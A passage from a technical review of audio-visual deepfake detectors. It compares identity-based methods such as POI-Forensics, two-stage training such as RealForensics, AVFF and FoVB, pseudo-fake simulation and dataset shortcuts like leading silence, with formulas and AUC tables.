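x is the embedding and τ is 0.01. The denominator sums over all other segments in the batch, and the numerator sums over only those of the same person, the positives. This is InfoNCE with several positives instead of one. Each batch holds eight segments from each of eight people, so a segment has 7 positives and 56 negatives, and a network that scored all of them equally would have a loss of log(63/7) = 2.20. The loss adds the positives before taking the logarithm, so one or two close ones are enough to make it small. A person who looks different with and without a beard can therefore occupy two separate regions of the embedding space.

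Cozzolino and colleagues apply this loss to the faces, to the voices, and to the sum of the face and voice similarities. No term compares a voice directly with a face, so POI-Forensics learns to recognise a person by face and by voice, but not which voices go with which faces.

### Comparing a clip with genuine footage

To test a clip, the user has to say whom it claims to show and supply at least ten genuine videos of that person, each about 30 seconds long. This gives 100 reference segments, and the networks need no retraining. For each three-second segment of the suspect clip, the detector finds the closest reference segment by face, by voice and by the sum of both. It then puts each similarity s on a common scale:

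ŝ = (s − μ) / σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the same measure when the person's genuine videos are compared with each other. The detector keeps the lowest of the three scaled scores and averages these over the clip.

Suppose a politician's genuine segments have an average voice similarity of −40 with a standard deviation of 5. A new segment at −55 gets a score of −3, which is very unusual for her. If scores follow a normal distribution, a threshold of −1.28 wrongly flags 10% of genuine segments on one measure. Using the lowest score from three measures raises that rate, to 27% if the measures were independent, and averaging over the clip changes it again. It is therefore safer to set the threshold using spare genuine clips than to take it from the formula.

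The next table gives results on fakes of more than 140 people from FakeAVCeleb and KoDF. The first four numeric columns are AUCs, and the last is the share of fakes detected using the combined score, at a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of real clips.

| What is fake | Face | Voice | Sum of both | Combined score | Fakes caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture only, with the person's own voice | 78.3% | 49.1% | 68.8% | 71.4% | 37.3% |
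| Picture only, with someone else's voice | 73.1% | 96.0% | 94.6% | 96.0% | 94.5% |
| Sound only | 49.5% | 95.2% | 83.2% | 90.9% | 76.6% |
| Picture and sound | 70.8% | 98.8% | 96.4% | 97.5% | 95.6% |

The second row covers the face swap that keeps its original sound. The combined score catches 94.5% of these fakes, almost entirely because the voice belongs to someone other than the person whose face is shown. The voice measure alone does at least as well as the combined score in every row but the first. The first row includes lip-sync fakes driven by the person's own speech, and there the voice measure doesn't help and the detector misses most of the fakes.

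The amount of footage also matters. One three-second segment was enough to detect face swaps almost perfectly. For fakes that change a person's expression or mouth movements, AUC started at 70% with one segment and levelled off at 80% after about 20 seconds. For the reference footage, variety mattered more than quantity. With a single reference video, AUC never rose above about 84%, however long the video was, but it reached 92% with 40 or more segments from several videos.

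### Results on clean and compressed video

Cozzolino and colleagues also compared POI-Forensics with other detectors on four datasets. Two of these, pDFDC (the preview of Facebook's Deepfake Detection Challenge) and DF-TIMIT, consist of face swaps. The researchers tested every clip at ordinary quality and again after heavy compression of picture and sound. The table gives AUC for POI-Forensics, ID-Reveal, which compares facial movement with reference videos but ignores sound, and RealForensics after further training on labelled fakes from FaceForensics++.

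| Test set | POI-Forensics, ordinary | POI-Forensics, compressed | ID-Reveal, ordinary | ID-Reveal, compressed | RealForensics, ordinary | RealForensics, compressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pDFDC | 95.2% | 93.9% | 91.3% | 86.5% | 85.2% | 55.8% |
| DF-TIMIT | 99.2% | 98.2% | 99.0% | 93.6% | 100.0% | 81.1% |
| FakeAVCeleb | 94.1% | 94.4% | 70.2% | 70.8% | 88.3% | 52.9% |
| KoDF | 89.9% | 89.0% | 87.6% | 85.0% | 95.6% | 88.0% |
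| Average | 94.6% | 93.9% | 87.0% | 84.0% | 92.3% | 69.4% |

At ordinary quality POI-Forensics leads by only two points, and RealForensics beats it on KoDF. Compression lowers POI-Forensics' score by less than a point on average and RealForensics' by 23 points. The sound of a voice and the shape of a face probably survive compression better than fine traces of forgery. Cozzolino and colleagues also trained their networks on deliberately compressed and blurred clips, which may also explain the smaller drop.

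Average accuracy at a fixed threshold was lower, 85.0% on ordinary video and 82.1% on compressed video, so the detector ranks clips better than it classifies them. Strong random noise in both picture and sound cut its AUC on part of KoDF from 89.9% to 74.2%. The detector also did worse on faces in profile, which are rare in its training footage.

### Matching an unfamiliar voice to an unfamiliar face

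Most people who appear in a suspect clip have no reference set, so for them a detector has to rely on what a voice reveals about a face in general. *Seeing Voices and Hearing Faces* (2018) describes a network that received three seconds of speech and two photographs and had to pick the speaker. It was right 81.0% of the time, compared with 81.3% for human volunteers. When both photographs showed Americans of the same gender and a similar age, the network's accuracy fell to 63.9% and the volunteers' to 57.1%, where guessing gives 50%.

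Gender accounts for most of the accuracy in matching a voice to one of two photographs. If half the speakers are women, two random photographs differ in gender half the time, so a program that recognised only gender, and guessed when both photographs showed the same gender, would score 75%. A voice therefore reveals gender, something about age and perhaps origin, and only a little more about the individual.

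Later networks have improved on this modestly. *Face-Voice Association with Inductive Bias for Maximum Class Separation* (Moscati, Kats and colleagues, 2026) reports an equal error rate of 22.9% on people absent from training, against 29.6% for the method in *Learnable PINs*. These tests mix genders, which makes the task easier. A baseline in the *Face-voice Association across LAnguages and Gender (FLAG) 2027 Challenge Evaluation Plan* (Moscati, Khandoker and colleagues, 2026) had an error of 29.1% on English speech, which rose to 39.4% when the wrong face was always of the same gender as the right one. Language also affects the error. *Linking Faces and Voices Across Languages* (Moscati, Abdullah and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that used speech in a language absent from training, where the baseline's error was 41.6% and the best team's was 24.0%.

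Forgers usually pick an actor of the same gender as the target, so the same-gender error rate is more relevant for deepfakes. That rate is near 40%, which is too high to justify calling a video fake.

In *Voice-Face Homogeneity Tells Deepfake*, Cheng, Guo and colleagues (2022) built VFD, a detector that checks whether a voice and a face belong to the same person. They trained it on VoxCeleb2 with InfoNCE, matching each voice clip to an image of the same person's face as the positive and using other people's faces as negatives. Trained on real footage alone, it scored an AUC of 76.1% on FakeAVCeleb and 53.4%, close to guessing, on the full Deepfake Detection Challenge data. Further training on labelled fakes from each dataset raised these scores to 86.1% and 85.1%. Nearly all of its ability on the Challenge data therefore came from training on fakes, and it may have learned to detect features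 of them other than mismatched identity. Even with that training, VFD trails timing-based detectors. Liang and colleagues report 82.5% for it on FakeAVCeleb, well below their own SpeechForensics.

Generators may also defeat this check. *Can Current Detectors Catch Face-to-Voice Deepfake Attacks?* (2025) examines a system that produces a voice from a picture of a face. A matching network would presumably score such a voice as a very good match for the face.

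### Identity checks in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has tried to use less reference footage. The detector in *Referee* (Boo, Lee and Lee, 2025) needs one genuine clip of about three seconds. It learns from labelled fakes in FakeAVCeleb to compare the identity in that clip with the identity in the suspect video, and to check synchronisation. It scored an AUC of 99.4% on 200 KoDF clips and 79.8% on FaceForensics++, where ID-Reveal, trained without fakes, scored 81.3%.

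The identity comparison probably doesn't explain the KoDF result. When Boo and colleagues removed the reference clip's contribution, AUC on FakeAVCeleb fell only from 99.7% to 99.3%. They didn't repeat that test on KoDF or FaceForensics++, where it would have been more informative.

Boo and colleagues also ran POI-Forensics, which scored 51.3% on FaceForensics++ and 70.5% on their KoDF clips. The KoDF score is far below the 89.9% that Cozzolino and colleagues report for that dataset. The fakes in the new KoDF test were all driven by audio, and KoDF's sound is genuine. If the voices belonged to the people shown, 70.5% is close to the 71.4% that POI-Forensics scored on such fakes in its own tests. The FaceForensics++ result is harder to explain, but if POI-Forensics received the same three-second reference as Referee, it had about a hundredth of the footage it was designed for.

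Another approach is to check whether a face's identity stays stable within a single clip. Norman and Farid (2025), in *Detecting Deepfake Talking Heads from Facial Biometric Anomalies*, ran a face-recognition network on every frame and compared every pair of frames. In face swaps, the similarity between frames varied either more or less than in real faces. A classifier trained on labelled fakes was 96.6% accurate on swaps made with the same tool, given nearly three minutes of video, but 48.3% accurate on an older collection of swaps. Cutting the video's data rate by a quarter lowered the same-tool accuracy to 71.6%. *SELFI* (2025) reports that classifiers using only face-recognition embeddings transfer between some types of face swap, but poorly to and from NeuralTextures, which changes a person's expression but not their identity.

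For voices, a detector may not need special training. Gerstner (2026), in *Audio Avatar Fingerprinting*, used TitaNet, an off-the-shelf speaker-verification network trained only on real speech, to compare suspect recordings with genuine ones of the same person. On recordings of 58 celebrities and politicians, with fakes collected online, TitaNet's AUC was 91%, the same as POI-Forensics. On converted voices of 46 people, with about two minutes of reference speech each, its AUC was 98%. Voice conversion that keeps the rhythm of speech can thus be detected with reference speech, at least for the one conversion tool tested.

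### Missing references, ageing voices and good clones

Such a detector needs reference footage of the person, which limits whom it can protect. Hours of genuine footage from many settings exist for a head of government, but when a private person is impersonated in a video call, her boss may have no trusted footage to compare it with. The references also have to be genuine, and the user has to know whom the clip is meant to show. Norman and Farid argue that methods needing a separate model for each person are unlikely to scale. POI-Forensics doesn't need a separate model for each person, but somebody still has to collect and check the footage.

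A genuine clip can fail the check when the person or the recording has changed. *VoxKnesset* (2026), which follows speakers in the Israeli parliament for up to 15 years, reports that the equal error rate of speaker verification more than doubled over a 15-year gap, even with the strongest network. Some of that increase may come from new microphones rather than older voices, and the data can't fully separate the two. *VoxAging* (2025) also finds that verification gets worse as speakers age, with larger changes in women and in people between 40 and 50.

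The scaling step in POI-Forensics makes this worse if the references are too alike. In the earlier example, a segment at −55 scored −3 because the politician's reference clips varied little. If the clips had covered more years and rooms, with a mean of −45 and a standard deviation of 12, the same segment would have scored −0.8 and passed. A wider spread also lets more fakes pass. A genuine interview with a dubbed voice would fail however varied the references were, because the voice is someone else's.

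The opposite error is accepting a clone as the real person. Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis*, tested a speaker-verification network set to accept only one stranger in 10,000. It accepted between 43% and 83% of cloned recordings as the real speaker, depending on the cloning system. This is consistent with Gerstner's 98%, because clones can score lower than genuine recordings, which gives a high AUC, and still score well above strangers. A threshold based on the person's own recordings, as in POI-Forensics, would catch more clones than one chosen to keep out strangers. But the clones' average similarity to the real speaker was 0.56 to 0.68, and two genuine recordings of one speaker typically score 0.6 to 0.8, so no threshold would cleanly separate the best clones from genuine recordings.

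The risk is greatest when the forger copies both face and voice. Cheng and colleagues warn that VFD may fail on such clips, because good copies of both leave no mismatch to detect. *Vulnerability of Automatic Identity Recognition to Audio-Visual Deepfakes* (2023) reports that fakes tuned to a particular person got past face and speaker recognition more than 90% of the time. POI-Forensics did best on fakes that altered both streams, with an AUC of 97.5%, but those came from FakeAVCeleb, whose voice-cloning tool dates from 2018. That AUC came mostly from the voice measure, so it is the figure most likely to fall as cloning improves.

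## Adding simulated or labelled fakes after the first training

A face swap on an actor with a similar voice, or a careful copy of both face and voice, can pass checks of timing and identity. It may still contain artifacts in the audio or video alone, such as vocoder noise or blending seams, but training only on real footage doesn't teach a detector to respond to them. Many researchers therefore add a second round of training that includes fakes, either labelled forgeries from a dataset or real clips altered to resemble forgeries.

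### The two-stage recipe

In the first stage, a network learns from real clips how sound and picture go together, by one of the methods described earlier. In the second, the developer attaches a classifier that outputs p, the probability that a clip is fake, and trains it on real and fake clips with the cross-entropy loss

L = −[ y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ]

where y is 1 for a fake and 0 for a real clip. A fake that gets a p of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss, and one that gets 0.1 adds 2.30.

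The developer's main choice is how much of the first network can change in the second stage. If the developer freezes the network, the classifier can use only the information kept from the first stage. If every weight can change, training may overwrite what the network learned about real speech with features specific to the generators in the training set.

Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Self-supervised Transformer for Deepfake Detection*, first trained a network to bring embeddings of lip movement close to the matching speech embeddings and push them away from others. They then adjusted only part of the network on deepfakes. Until then, networks were commonly trained first on lip reading, which needs transcripts. The new method did as well or better without transcripts, and it improved with more real footage.

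### Keeping the first task during the second stage

RealForensics deals with the overwriting problem by continuing the first task. Its first stage is the teacher-student training described earlier, on 500,000 clips of people speaking. In the second stage, Haliassos and colleagues discard the sound, because many forgery datasets don't include it, and train a picture-only detector with two outputs. One classifies the clip, and the other has to reproduce the embeddings that the frozen video teacher gives for real clips. The total loss is

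L = Lₛ + w · average over real clips of |q(f(x)) − t(x)|²

where Lₛ is the classification loss, f is the network that both tasks share, q is a small extra piece that makes the prediction, t is the teacher and w is 1. As in the first stage, this distance depends only on the cosine between the two embeddings. A network that classified clips purely by a generator's fingerprints, and discarded what it knew about facial movement, would do badly on the second term. Each batch has 256 real clips and 32 fakes.

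In an ablation, Haliassos and colleagues trained on FaceForensics++ and tested on FaceShifter and DeeperForensics, two sets of face swaps made with other tools. Without the first stage, accuracy was 82.1% on FaceShifter and 83.1% on DeeperForensics. Starting from the first stage's weights and training normally raised it to 95.0% and 95.2%, and also keeping the prediction task raised it to 97.1% on both. Most of the gain therefore came from the starting weights. Adding real clips to an ordinary classifier also helped, but much less.

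The real clips in FaceShifter and DeeperForensics come from FaceForensics++, so those two tests change only the forgery. Celeb-DF, another collection of face swaps, and the Deepfake Detection Challenge data (DFDC) also change the footage, and the AUCs on them are lower.

| Test set | Same network, no first stage | RealForensics | RealForensics with VoxCeleb2 as the real footage |
|---|---|---|---|
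| FaceShifter | 87.9% | 99.7% | 99.3% |
| DeeperForensics | 89.3% | 99.3% | 98.8% |
| Celeb-DF | 69.4% | 86.9% | 82.9% |
| DFDC | 68.1% | 75.9% | 78.9% |

RealForensics also scored 71.8% on ForgeryNet, a larger and more varied collection. Haliassos and colleagues held out each of the four forgery methods in FaceForensics++ in turn and trained on the other three. The lowest AUC was 97.1%, on FaceSwap, where the network without the first training stage scored 87.9%.

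Making RealForensics contrastive by adding negatives barely changed its accuracy (96.4% and 96.8%). Replacing its first stage with the method of *Perfect match*, which takes its negatives from the same clip, lowered accuracy to 91.4% on FaceShifter and 87.9% on DeeperForensics. Haliassos and colleagues attribute this drop to the loss of identity information. But *Perfect match* uses five-frame windows, and RealForensics also scored low when cut to five frames (87.9% and 88.2%), so the short window may explain the drop instead.

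Using the whole face instead of a mouth crop raised the AUC on FaceSwap from 88.9% to 97.1%, as one would expect, since a face swap can leave a seam anywhere on the face. However, RealForensics does not use the audio, so it cannot detect a cloned voice laid over a genuine video.

### Rebuilding hidden sound and picture

Oorloff, Koppisetti and colleagues (2024), in *AVFF*, keep both streams throughout. They found in early experiments that a contrastive loss alone did not tie sound and picture together strongly enough, so they added a reconstruction task. The first stage uses real clips from LRS3 and works as follows:

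1. It cuts 3.2 seconds of sound and face into eight slices of 0.4 seconds, and an encoder for each stream turns the slices into embeddings.
2. It hides half the sound slices, and hides the picture for the other half. If the sound of slice 1 is hidden, its picture stays visible.
3. One small network predicts the hidden picture embeddings from the sound of the same moments, and another predicts the hidden sound embeddings from the picture.
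4. Decoders rebuild the original frames and spectrogram from the mixture of true and predicted embeddings. The reconstruction loss counts errors only in the hidden slices.

The first stage combines a reconstruction loss, weighted 1, with a contrastive loss across clips, weighted 0.01. In the second stage, the classifier receives each stream's embeddings and the embeddings predicted for it from the other stream. Oorloff and colleagues then train the entire system on 70% of FakeAVCeleb.

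On the remaining 30%, AVFF reached an AUC of 99.1%, compared with 89.2% for the best earlier audio-visual method in the paper's comparison. Its accuracy was 98.6%, which is less impressive than it looks because calling every clip fake would score about 97.5%.

When the first stage used only the contrastive loss, AUC fell to 90.3%. That version also lacked the predicted embeddings, but a detector trained with the full first stage scored 97.6% without them, so reconstruction itself accounts for about seven points. When Oorloff and colleagues hid slices at random instead of in complementary halves, AUC fell to 90.7%.

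They also froze everything learned from real clips and trained only a classifier on top. AUC was 85.3% with a small neural network and 88.9% with a support vector machine, a simpler kind of classifier. The embeddings learned from real clips therefore separate many fakes from genuine clips, but training the network on fakes as well adds at least ten points on this dataset. This test cannot show how much of that gain is specific to FakeAVCeleb's generators.

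Oorloff and colleagues warn that AVFF will struggle with late or mismatched sound, several speakers, and masks or hands over the mouth. They suggest that later versions should preserve more of the evidence found in the audio or video alone.

### Predicting shifts, and doing without the first stage

*A-V Representation Learning via Audio Shift Prediction for Multimodal Deepfake Detection* (2026) first trains a network to predict how far the sound in a real video has been shifted. The method divides the video into segments of eight frames (0.32 seconds) and moves the sound of every segment except the first and last by anything from seven frames early to seven frames late. For each segment, the network chooses among the 15 possible shifts. Because the shift varies within a clip, the training resembles a short edit more closely than shifting the whole video's sound by one amount would.

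The classifier then receives embeddings of the sound, embeddings of the picture, and embeddings from the part of the network that compares the two. According to *A-V Representation Learning via Audio Shift Prediction for Multimodal Deepfake Detection*, the pretrained parts need no adjustment to the fakes.

Its ablation removes the first training stage and uses ready-made speech and face encoders with the same labelled fakes from FakeAVCeleb. The middle rows of the table give results for tests on one category of fake that was left out of training.

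| Test | AUC without the first stage | AUC with it |
|---|---|---|
| FakeAVCeleb, all categories in training | 91.9% | 97.6% |
| Held out: cloned voice, real video | 97.2% | 99.5% |
| Held out: Wav2Lip, real sound | 66.7% | 99.1% |
| Held out: Wav2Lip, cloned voice | 98.3% | 98.5% |
| Held out: FaceSwap and Wav2Lip, cloned voice | 99.2% | 99.3% |
| Held out: FSGAN and Wav2Lip, cloned voice | 99.9% | 99.3% |
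| KoDF | 62.7% | 99.8% |

The first stage makes almost no difference in four of the five held-out tests and a very large difference in the fifth. This is probably because, when Wav2Lip fakes with real sound are held out, every fake left in training has a cloned voice, so a classifier can succeed in training by recognising the clone and then fail when the voice is genuine. KoDF's sound is also all genuine, and the classifier without the first stage does badly there too. Learning synchronisation first seems to give the classifier another cue. The four easy tests are weak evidence about new tools, because the training data still includes fakes made with the voice cloner and Wav2Lip.

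Synchronisation embeddings are not enough by themselves. A classifier using only these embeddings, which compare sound and picture, had an AUC of 80.3%, against 95.5% with the separate sound and picture embeddings and 97.6% with all three. On 642 clips where the network predicted no shift anywhere, 505 of them fake, the full system's AUC was 87.8%, so it still catches many well-synchronised fakes but does clearly worse on them.

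*Intra-Modal and Cross-Modal Synchronization for Audio-Visual Deepfake Detection and Temporal Localization* (2025) tries to close this gap in the first stage. It trains on real videos to learn timing within each stream as well as between the two, so a break in the video's timing alone can count as evidence. In *Next-Frame Feature Prediction for Multimodal Deepfake Detection and Temporal Localization* (2025), Anshul, Gopal and colleagues, who had also written the earlier paper, go further and drop the separate stage on real videos. They argue that methods centred on mismatch between the streams may miss signs of forgery within one stream, and so fail when a forger keeps the two aligned.

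Nie, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Generalizable Deepfake Detection via Forgery-aware Audio-Visual Adaptation*, also do without audio-visual pretraining. Their detector, FoVB, starts from general-purpose transformers, freezes them, and trains small added modules on labelled fakes. The modules in the early layers filter out smooth areas and keep fine texture, where forgery marks tend to lie. A later module summarises the clip as three lists of numbers: one for the picture, one for the sound and one for the relation between them. Each number is a draw from a Gaussian distribution whose mean and variance the module estimates. In outline, training maximises

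E[ log p(y | X, z) ] − KL( q(z | X, y) ‖ p(z | X) )

where X is the clip, y its label and z the three lists. The module estimates z in two ways during training, once with the label available (q) and once from the clip alone (p). The first term rewards lists that predict the label. The second, the KL divergence, measures how far apart the two estimates are, so training pulls them together. This is necessary because only p is available for a new clip. A further penalty discourages the three lists from overlapping, so that evidence from the sound doesn't swamp evidence from the picture.

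The table compares the three detectors that trained on FakeAVCeleb, using each team's own AUCs.

| Test | AVFF | Audio-shift prediction | FoVB |
|---|---|---|---|
| FakeAVCeleb | 99.1% | 97.6% | 99.7% |
| Held out: cloned voice, real video | 92.4% | 99.5% | 97.2% |
| Held out: Wav2Lip, real sound | 98.2% | 99.1% | 92.6% |
| Held out: Wav2Lip, cloned voice | 99.8% | 98.5% | 99.8% |
| Held out: FaceSwap and Wav2Lip, cloned voice | 100% | 99.3% | 99.6% |
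| Held out: FSGAN and Wav2Lip, cloned voice | 100% | 99.3% | 99.5% |
| KoDF | 95.5% | 99.8% | 94.3% |
| DFDC | 86.2% | 91.9% | 86.7% |

AVFF also scored 100% on DF-TIMIT. FoVB scored 90.7% on DefakeAVMiT, which has 6,480 fakes made from the genuine videos of the VidTIMIT collection, and 78.3% on IDForge, whose fakes speak whole sentences written by a language model. It scored 89.2% on LAV-DF, an older set of word-level edits, but Nie and colleagues extracted the forged segments from partly fake clips before testing, so this score does not measure whether FoVB can find a short edit inside a genuine recording.

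FoVB's weakest held-out result, 92.6%, is on Wav2Lip fakes with real sound, the same test on which the shift-prediction detector collapsed without its first stage. That would fit the idea that pretraining on real pairs matters most when only the lips are fake. But the 92.6% is in some doubt, because Nie and colleagues report an average of 99.6% over the four categories with altered video, while the four AUCs they list average 97.9%.

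The scores in the DFDC row are also less comparable than they look. AVFF and the shift-prediction detector were both tested on 3,215 clips, but the shift-prediction detector's AP of 99.2% is plausible alongside its AUC of 91.9% only if most of its clips were fake. AVFF's AP of 87.0% suggests a more even mix.

With only 2,000 training clips, FoVB still scored 99.4% on FakeAVCeleb and 92.1% on KoDF. Replacing the module that estimates the three lists with a plain attention layer lowered its KoDF score from 94.3% to 91.6%. Video compression hurt FoVB's performance more than most other kinds of damage, and FoVB fails on speakers who barely move their lips.

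### Blending a face into itself

Simulated fakes let a developer train a classifier without any forger's output. *SAVe* makes them from single frames. It takes a real frame, creates two slightly different versions by changing things such as colour, sharpness and position, and mixes them:

x̃ = M · xₛ + (1 − M) · xₜ

Here xₛ and xₜ are the two versions and M is a soft mask, close to 1 inside a chosen region of the face and 0 outside. At the edge of the region, where M is 0.5, a pixel with a brightness of 120 in one version and 110 in the other becomes 115. The mixed image has the faint seam of a pasted face, but the person, pose and background are unchanged, so the classifier can't use those to tell it from the original.

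SAVe trains three picture networks this way, with masks over the whole face, the lips, and the lower face. It also includes the alignment network of Smeu and colleagues, which is trained on real pairs. The next table gives AUCs on FakeAVCeleb for two of the picture networks and the alignment network. For the first three columns, the networks were trained on real clips from FakeAVCeleb. For the last two, they were trained on real clips from LipSyncTIMIT, a lip-sync collection built from 202 genuine videos of 43 speakers.

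| Forgery | Whole-face blending | Lip blending | Synchronisation | Lip blending, other footage | Synchronisation, other footage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceSwap | 98% | 97% | 86% | 93% | 69% |
| FSGAN | 100% | 97% | 89% | 84% | 72% |
| Wav2Lip | 100% | 98% | 96% | 83% | 89% |
| FaceSwap and Wav2Lip | 100% | 99% | 96% | 96% | 88% |
| FSGAN and Wav2Lip | 100% | 99% | 95% | 90% | 87% |
| Cloned voice, real video | 46% | 52% | 99% | 51% | 94% |

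Blending and synchronisation complement each other. Synchronisation is weakest on face swaps, which blending catches, but it catches cloned voices, on which a picture network performs at about chance. The difference is largest when the real training footage comes from a different source than the test footage. In that case, blending scores 93% on FaceSwap and 51% on cloned voices, while synchronisation scores 69% and 94%.

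Combining them is harder. SAVe converts each of the four scores to a logit, log(p/(1 − p)), averages them with equal weight and converts the result back. If the synchronisation network gives a clip 0.95 and the three picture networks each give it 0.3, the combined score is 0.53, which loses nearly all the evidence from synchronisation. This effect is visible in the results on LipSyncTIMIT, which has fakes from five lip-sync generators at three levels of compression. All the networks in this table trained on real clips from the set they were tested on.

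| Score | FakeAVCeleb, lip-sync fakes | LipSyncTIMIT, uncompressed | Moderate compression | Heavy compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-face blending | 100% | 85% | 80% | 49% |
| Lower-face blending | 99% | 85% | 81% | 47% |
| Lip blending | 98% | 81% | 76% | 48% |
| Synchronisation alone | 96% | 99% | 99% | 98% |
| Average of all four | 99% | 96% | 97% | 77% |

Heavy compression removes the seams, so three of the four scores become noise and pull the average down from 98% to 77%. On LipSyncTIMIT, the synchronisation score alone does better than the combination at every level of compression, although *SAVe* concludes that the combination is more stable than any single part. The combined score might well be worth using on face swaps, where the picture networks are strongest, but *SAVe* reports it only for lip-sync fakes. Giving each score a weight that falls as compression rises would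 be an obvious improvement.

### Shifting, blending and splicing a clip's own streams

*Generalizing Video DeepFake Detection by Self-generated Audio-Visual Pseudo-Fakes* simulates errors in time as well as in appearance. Using AV-HuBERT embeddings, it trains a classifier to distinguish 50,000 real VoxCeleb2 clips from copies with three kinds of small alterations.

- **Picture blending.** Within a window of 0.5 to 1.5 seconds, it mixes the face region of each frame with the face from two frames (0.08 seconds) earlier or later. The mixing fades in and out at the ends of the window, and the sound is unchanged.
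- **Sound blending.** It does the same to the spectrogram, using a copy shifted by 0.02 to 0.05 seconds, and turns the result back into sound. The picture is unchanged. The conversion back to sound may also leave noise like a vocoder's.
- **Splicing.** It replaces one frame and its sound with the most similar frame, and that frame's sound, from 0.5 to 1 second away in the same clip. Lips and speech still match, but both streams have a tiny jump.

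The splice imitates a forger who replaces a word in both the audio and the video, so the two match each other but not the surrounding footage. The table compares the AUCs with those of two detectors that use only unaltered real clips, then shows the effect of removing each alteration in turn.

| Detector | FakeAVCeleb | AV-Deepfake1M | AVLips |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpeechForensics | 98.8% | 68.2% | 92.4% |
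| AVH-Align | 94.6% | 83.5% | 86.6% |
| Pseudo-fakes, all three kinds | 97.8% | 89.2% | 97.6% |
| Without picture blending | 81.7% | 84.3% | 77.5% |
| Without sound blending | 97.1% | 87.7% | 97.7% |
| Without splicing | 97.9% | 79.5% | 95.4% |

Splicing adds almost ten points on AV-Deepfake1M, where the edits are short, but nothing on FakeAVCeleb, where they last the whole clip. Picture blending matters most. Without it, the detector averages 81.2%, below AVH-Align's 88.2%, so the gain over plain synchronisation depends heavily on this one distortion.

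On TalkingHeadBench, the detector scored 77.8% and AVH-Align scored 28.5%. Reversing AVH-Align's score would have given 71.5%, so the pseudo-fakes add less on this benchmark than the 49-point gap suggests.

Subtle alterations worked best. The average over the three datasets in the table was 94.9% with a two-frame shift in the picture, and about 92.7% with a shift of one frame or three. Blending the whole clip instead of a short window lowered the average to 91.9%. A very small shift gives the classifier hardly anything to learn, while a large one trains it to expect bigger errors than good forgeries contain.

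### What the choice of fakes decides

The same work also trained AVH-Align's network on labelled clips, with and without pseudo-fakes, after trimming the opening silence from every clip. The last row repeats the results of the detector trained on pseudo-fakes alone.

| Labelled fakes in training | Pseudo-fakes added | FakeAVCeleb | AV-Deepfake1M | AVLips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FakeAVCeleb | No | 99.9% | 57.7% | 98.3% |
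| FakeAVCeleb | Yes | 99.5% | 73.2% | 98.6% |
| AV-Deepfake1M | No | 94.7% | 99.2% | 87.9% |
| AV-Deepfake1M | Yes | 94.7% | 98.1% | 93.6% |
| None | Yes | 97.8% | 89.2% | 97.6% |

Labelled fakes help most when the test fakes resemble them. A detector trained on FakeAVCeleb does very well on AVLips, which also contains Wav2Lip fakes, but is close to guessing on the short edits in AV-Deepfake1M. Using pseudo-fakes closes about half the gap between that result and the 89.2% reached by the detector trained without labelled fakes. Training on fakes altered throughout seems to do some harm when the test fakes change only a single word. These results aren't directly comparable, though, because the FakeAVCeleb versions were trained on about 10,000 real clips and the detector without labelled fakes on 50,000.

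When the forger's tool is known and samples of its output are available, training on those labelled samples is likely to work better than simulation for detecting that tool's fakes. Training on AV-Deepfake1M's own fakes gives about 99% on that dataset, ten points more than any simulation achieved.

Training on simulated fakes also depends somewhat on labelled ones. The pseudo-fake method's settings, such as the two-frame shift, gave the best average on the same three datasets used for its main results, and a developer without labelled fakes could not have chosen them that way. The effect is probably small, since even the worst shift and window settings averaged above 91%, but a few points of the lead over AVH-Align may come from this tuning.

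Haliassos and colleagues found that when RealForensics is wrong, it is often confidently wrong. A classifier's p of 0.99 should therefore not be read as a 1% chance of error, whether it was trained on simulated or labelled fakes. Simulated fakes also contain only the errors their designer thought of. A fully generated video has no pasted region and no join between old and new footage, so fakes simulated by blending or splicing do not closely resemble it.

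## Hidden cues that inflate benchmark results

Training on labelled clips rewards a classifier for using any difference between the real ones and the fakes, including differences that have nothing to do with forgery. Researchers call these accidental differences shortcuts. If the program that made a dataset's fakes also lowered their volume slightly, a detector could score well by measuring loudness, then fail on a fake made with another program. Testing on held-out clips from the same dataset doesn't expose the problem, because the held-out fakes are quieter too.

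### Thirty milliseconds of silence

Smeu and colleagues found a shortcut of this kind in FakeAVCeleb and AV-Deepfake1M. They compared real clips with fakes that have both audio and video altered, measuring how long the sound at the start of each clip stays below an amplitude of 0.0005. The real clips have background noise from the start, while the fakes begin with about 25 to 30 milliseconds of silence, less than one video frame. Ranking clips by the length of this silence gives an AUC of 98.4% on FakeAVCeleb and 98.2% on AV-Deepfake1M. This beats their own detector, AVH-Align, on both datasets without using the face or the words.

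The result hardly depends on the definition of silence. Any small enough threshold works, and so does ranking clips by their loudest moment in the first 30 milliseconds. FakeAVCeleb has other biases. Silence at the end of the clip gives an AUC of over 99% there, and the maximum volume of the whole clip gives 67.6%. Both are close to chance on AV-Deepfake1M.

Smeu and colleagues suspect that the generated sound was slightly shorter than the video and that silence filled the gap, but they had no access to the software that made the fakes. The results by forgery type fit this explanation. On FakeAVCeleb, using opening silence to detect fakes scores 100% on cloned voices over real video, but only 62.4% on altered video with its original sound. Klemt and colleagues also found the silence in every FakeAVCeleb category that has cloned speech. AVLips and DFDC showed none of these biases. In some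 older speech-only collections, the real recordings start with silence and the synthetic ones don't, so a detector that learned to associate opening silence with fakes would mistake real recordings for fakes and fakes for real ones.

### What trimming does to the scores

To find out which detectors use the leading silence, Smeu and colleagues trimmed every test clip up to the first audible sound. They rounded each cut up to a whole number of frames and removed the same stretch of picture, which kept sound and picture aligned. They didn't retrain the detectors. RawNet2, which takes only the sound wave, and MDS, which measures the distance between sound and picture embeddings, had been trained on labelled fakes. AVAD, which looks for unusual patterns of delay between sound and picture, had been trained only on real clips.

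| Detector | FakeAVCeleb, original | FakeAVCeleb, trimmed | AV-Deepfake1M, original | AV-Deepfake1M, trimmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence alone | 98.4% | 54.8% | 98.2% | 50.6% |
| RawNet2 | 99.9% | 97.3% | 99.9% | 88.1% |
| MDS | 90.4% | 73.8% | 99.2% | 54.9% |
| AVAD | 95.2% | 95.2% | 52.9% | 52.9% |

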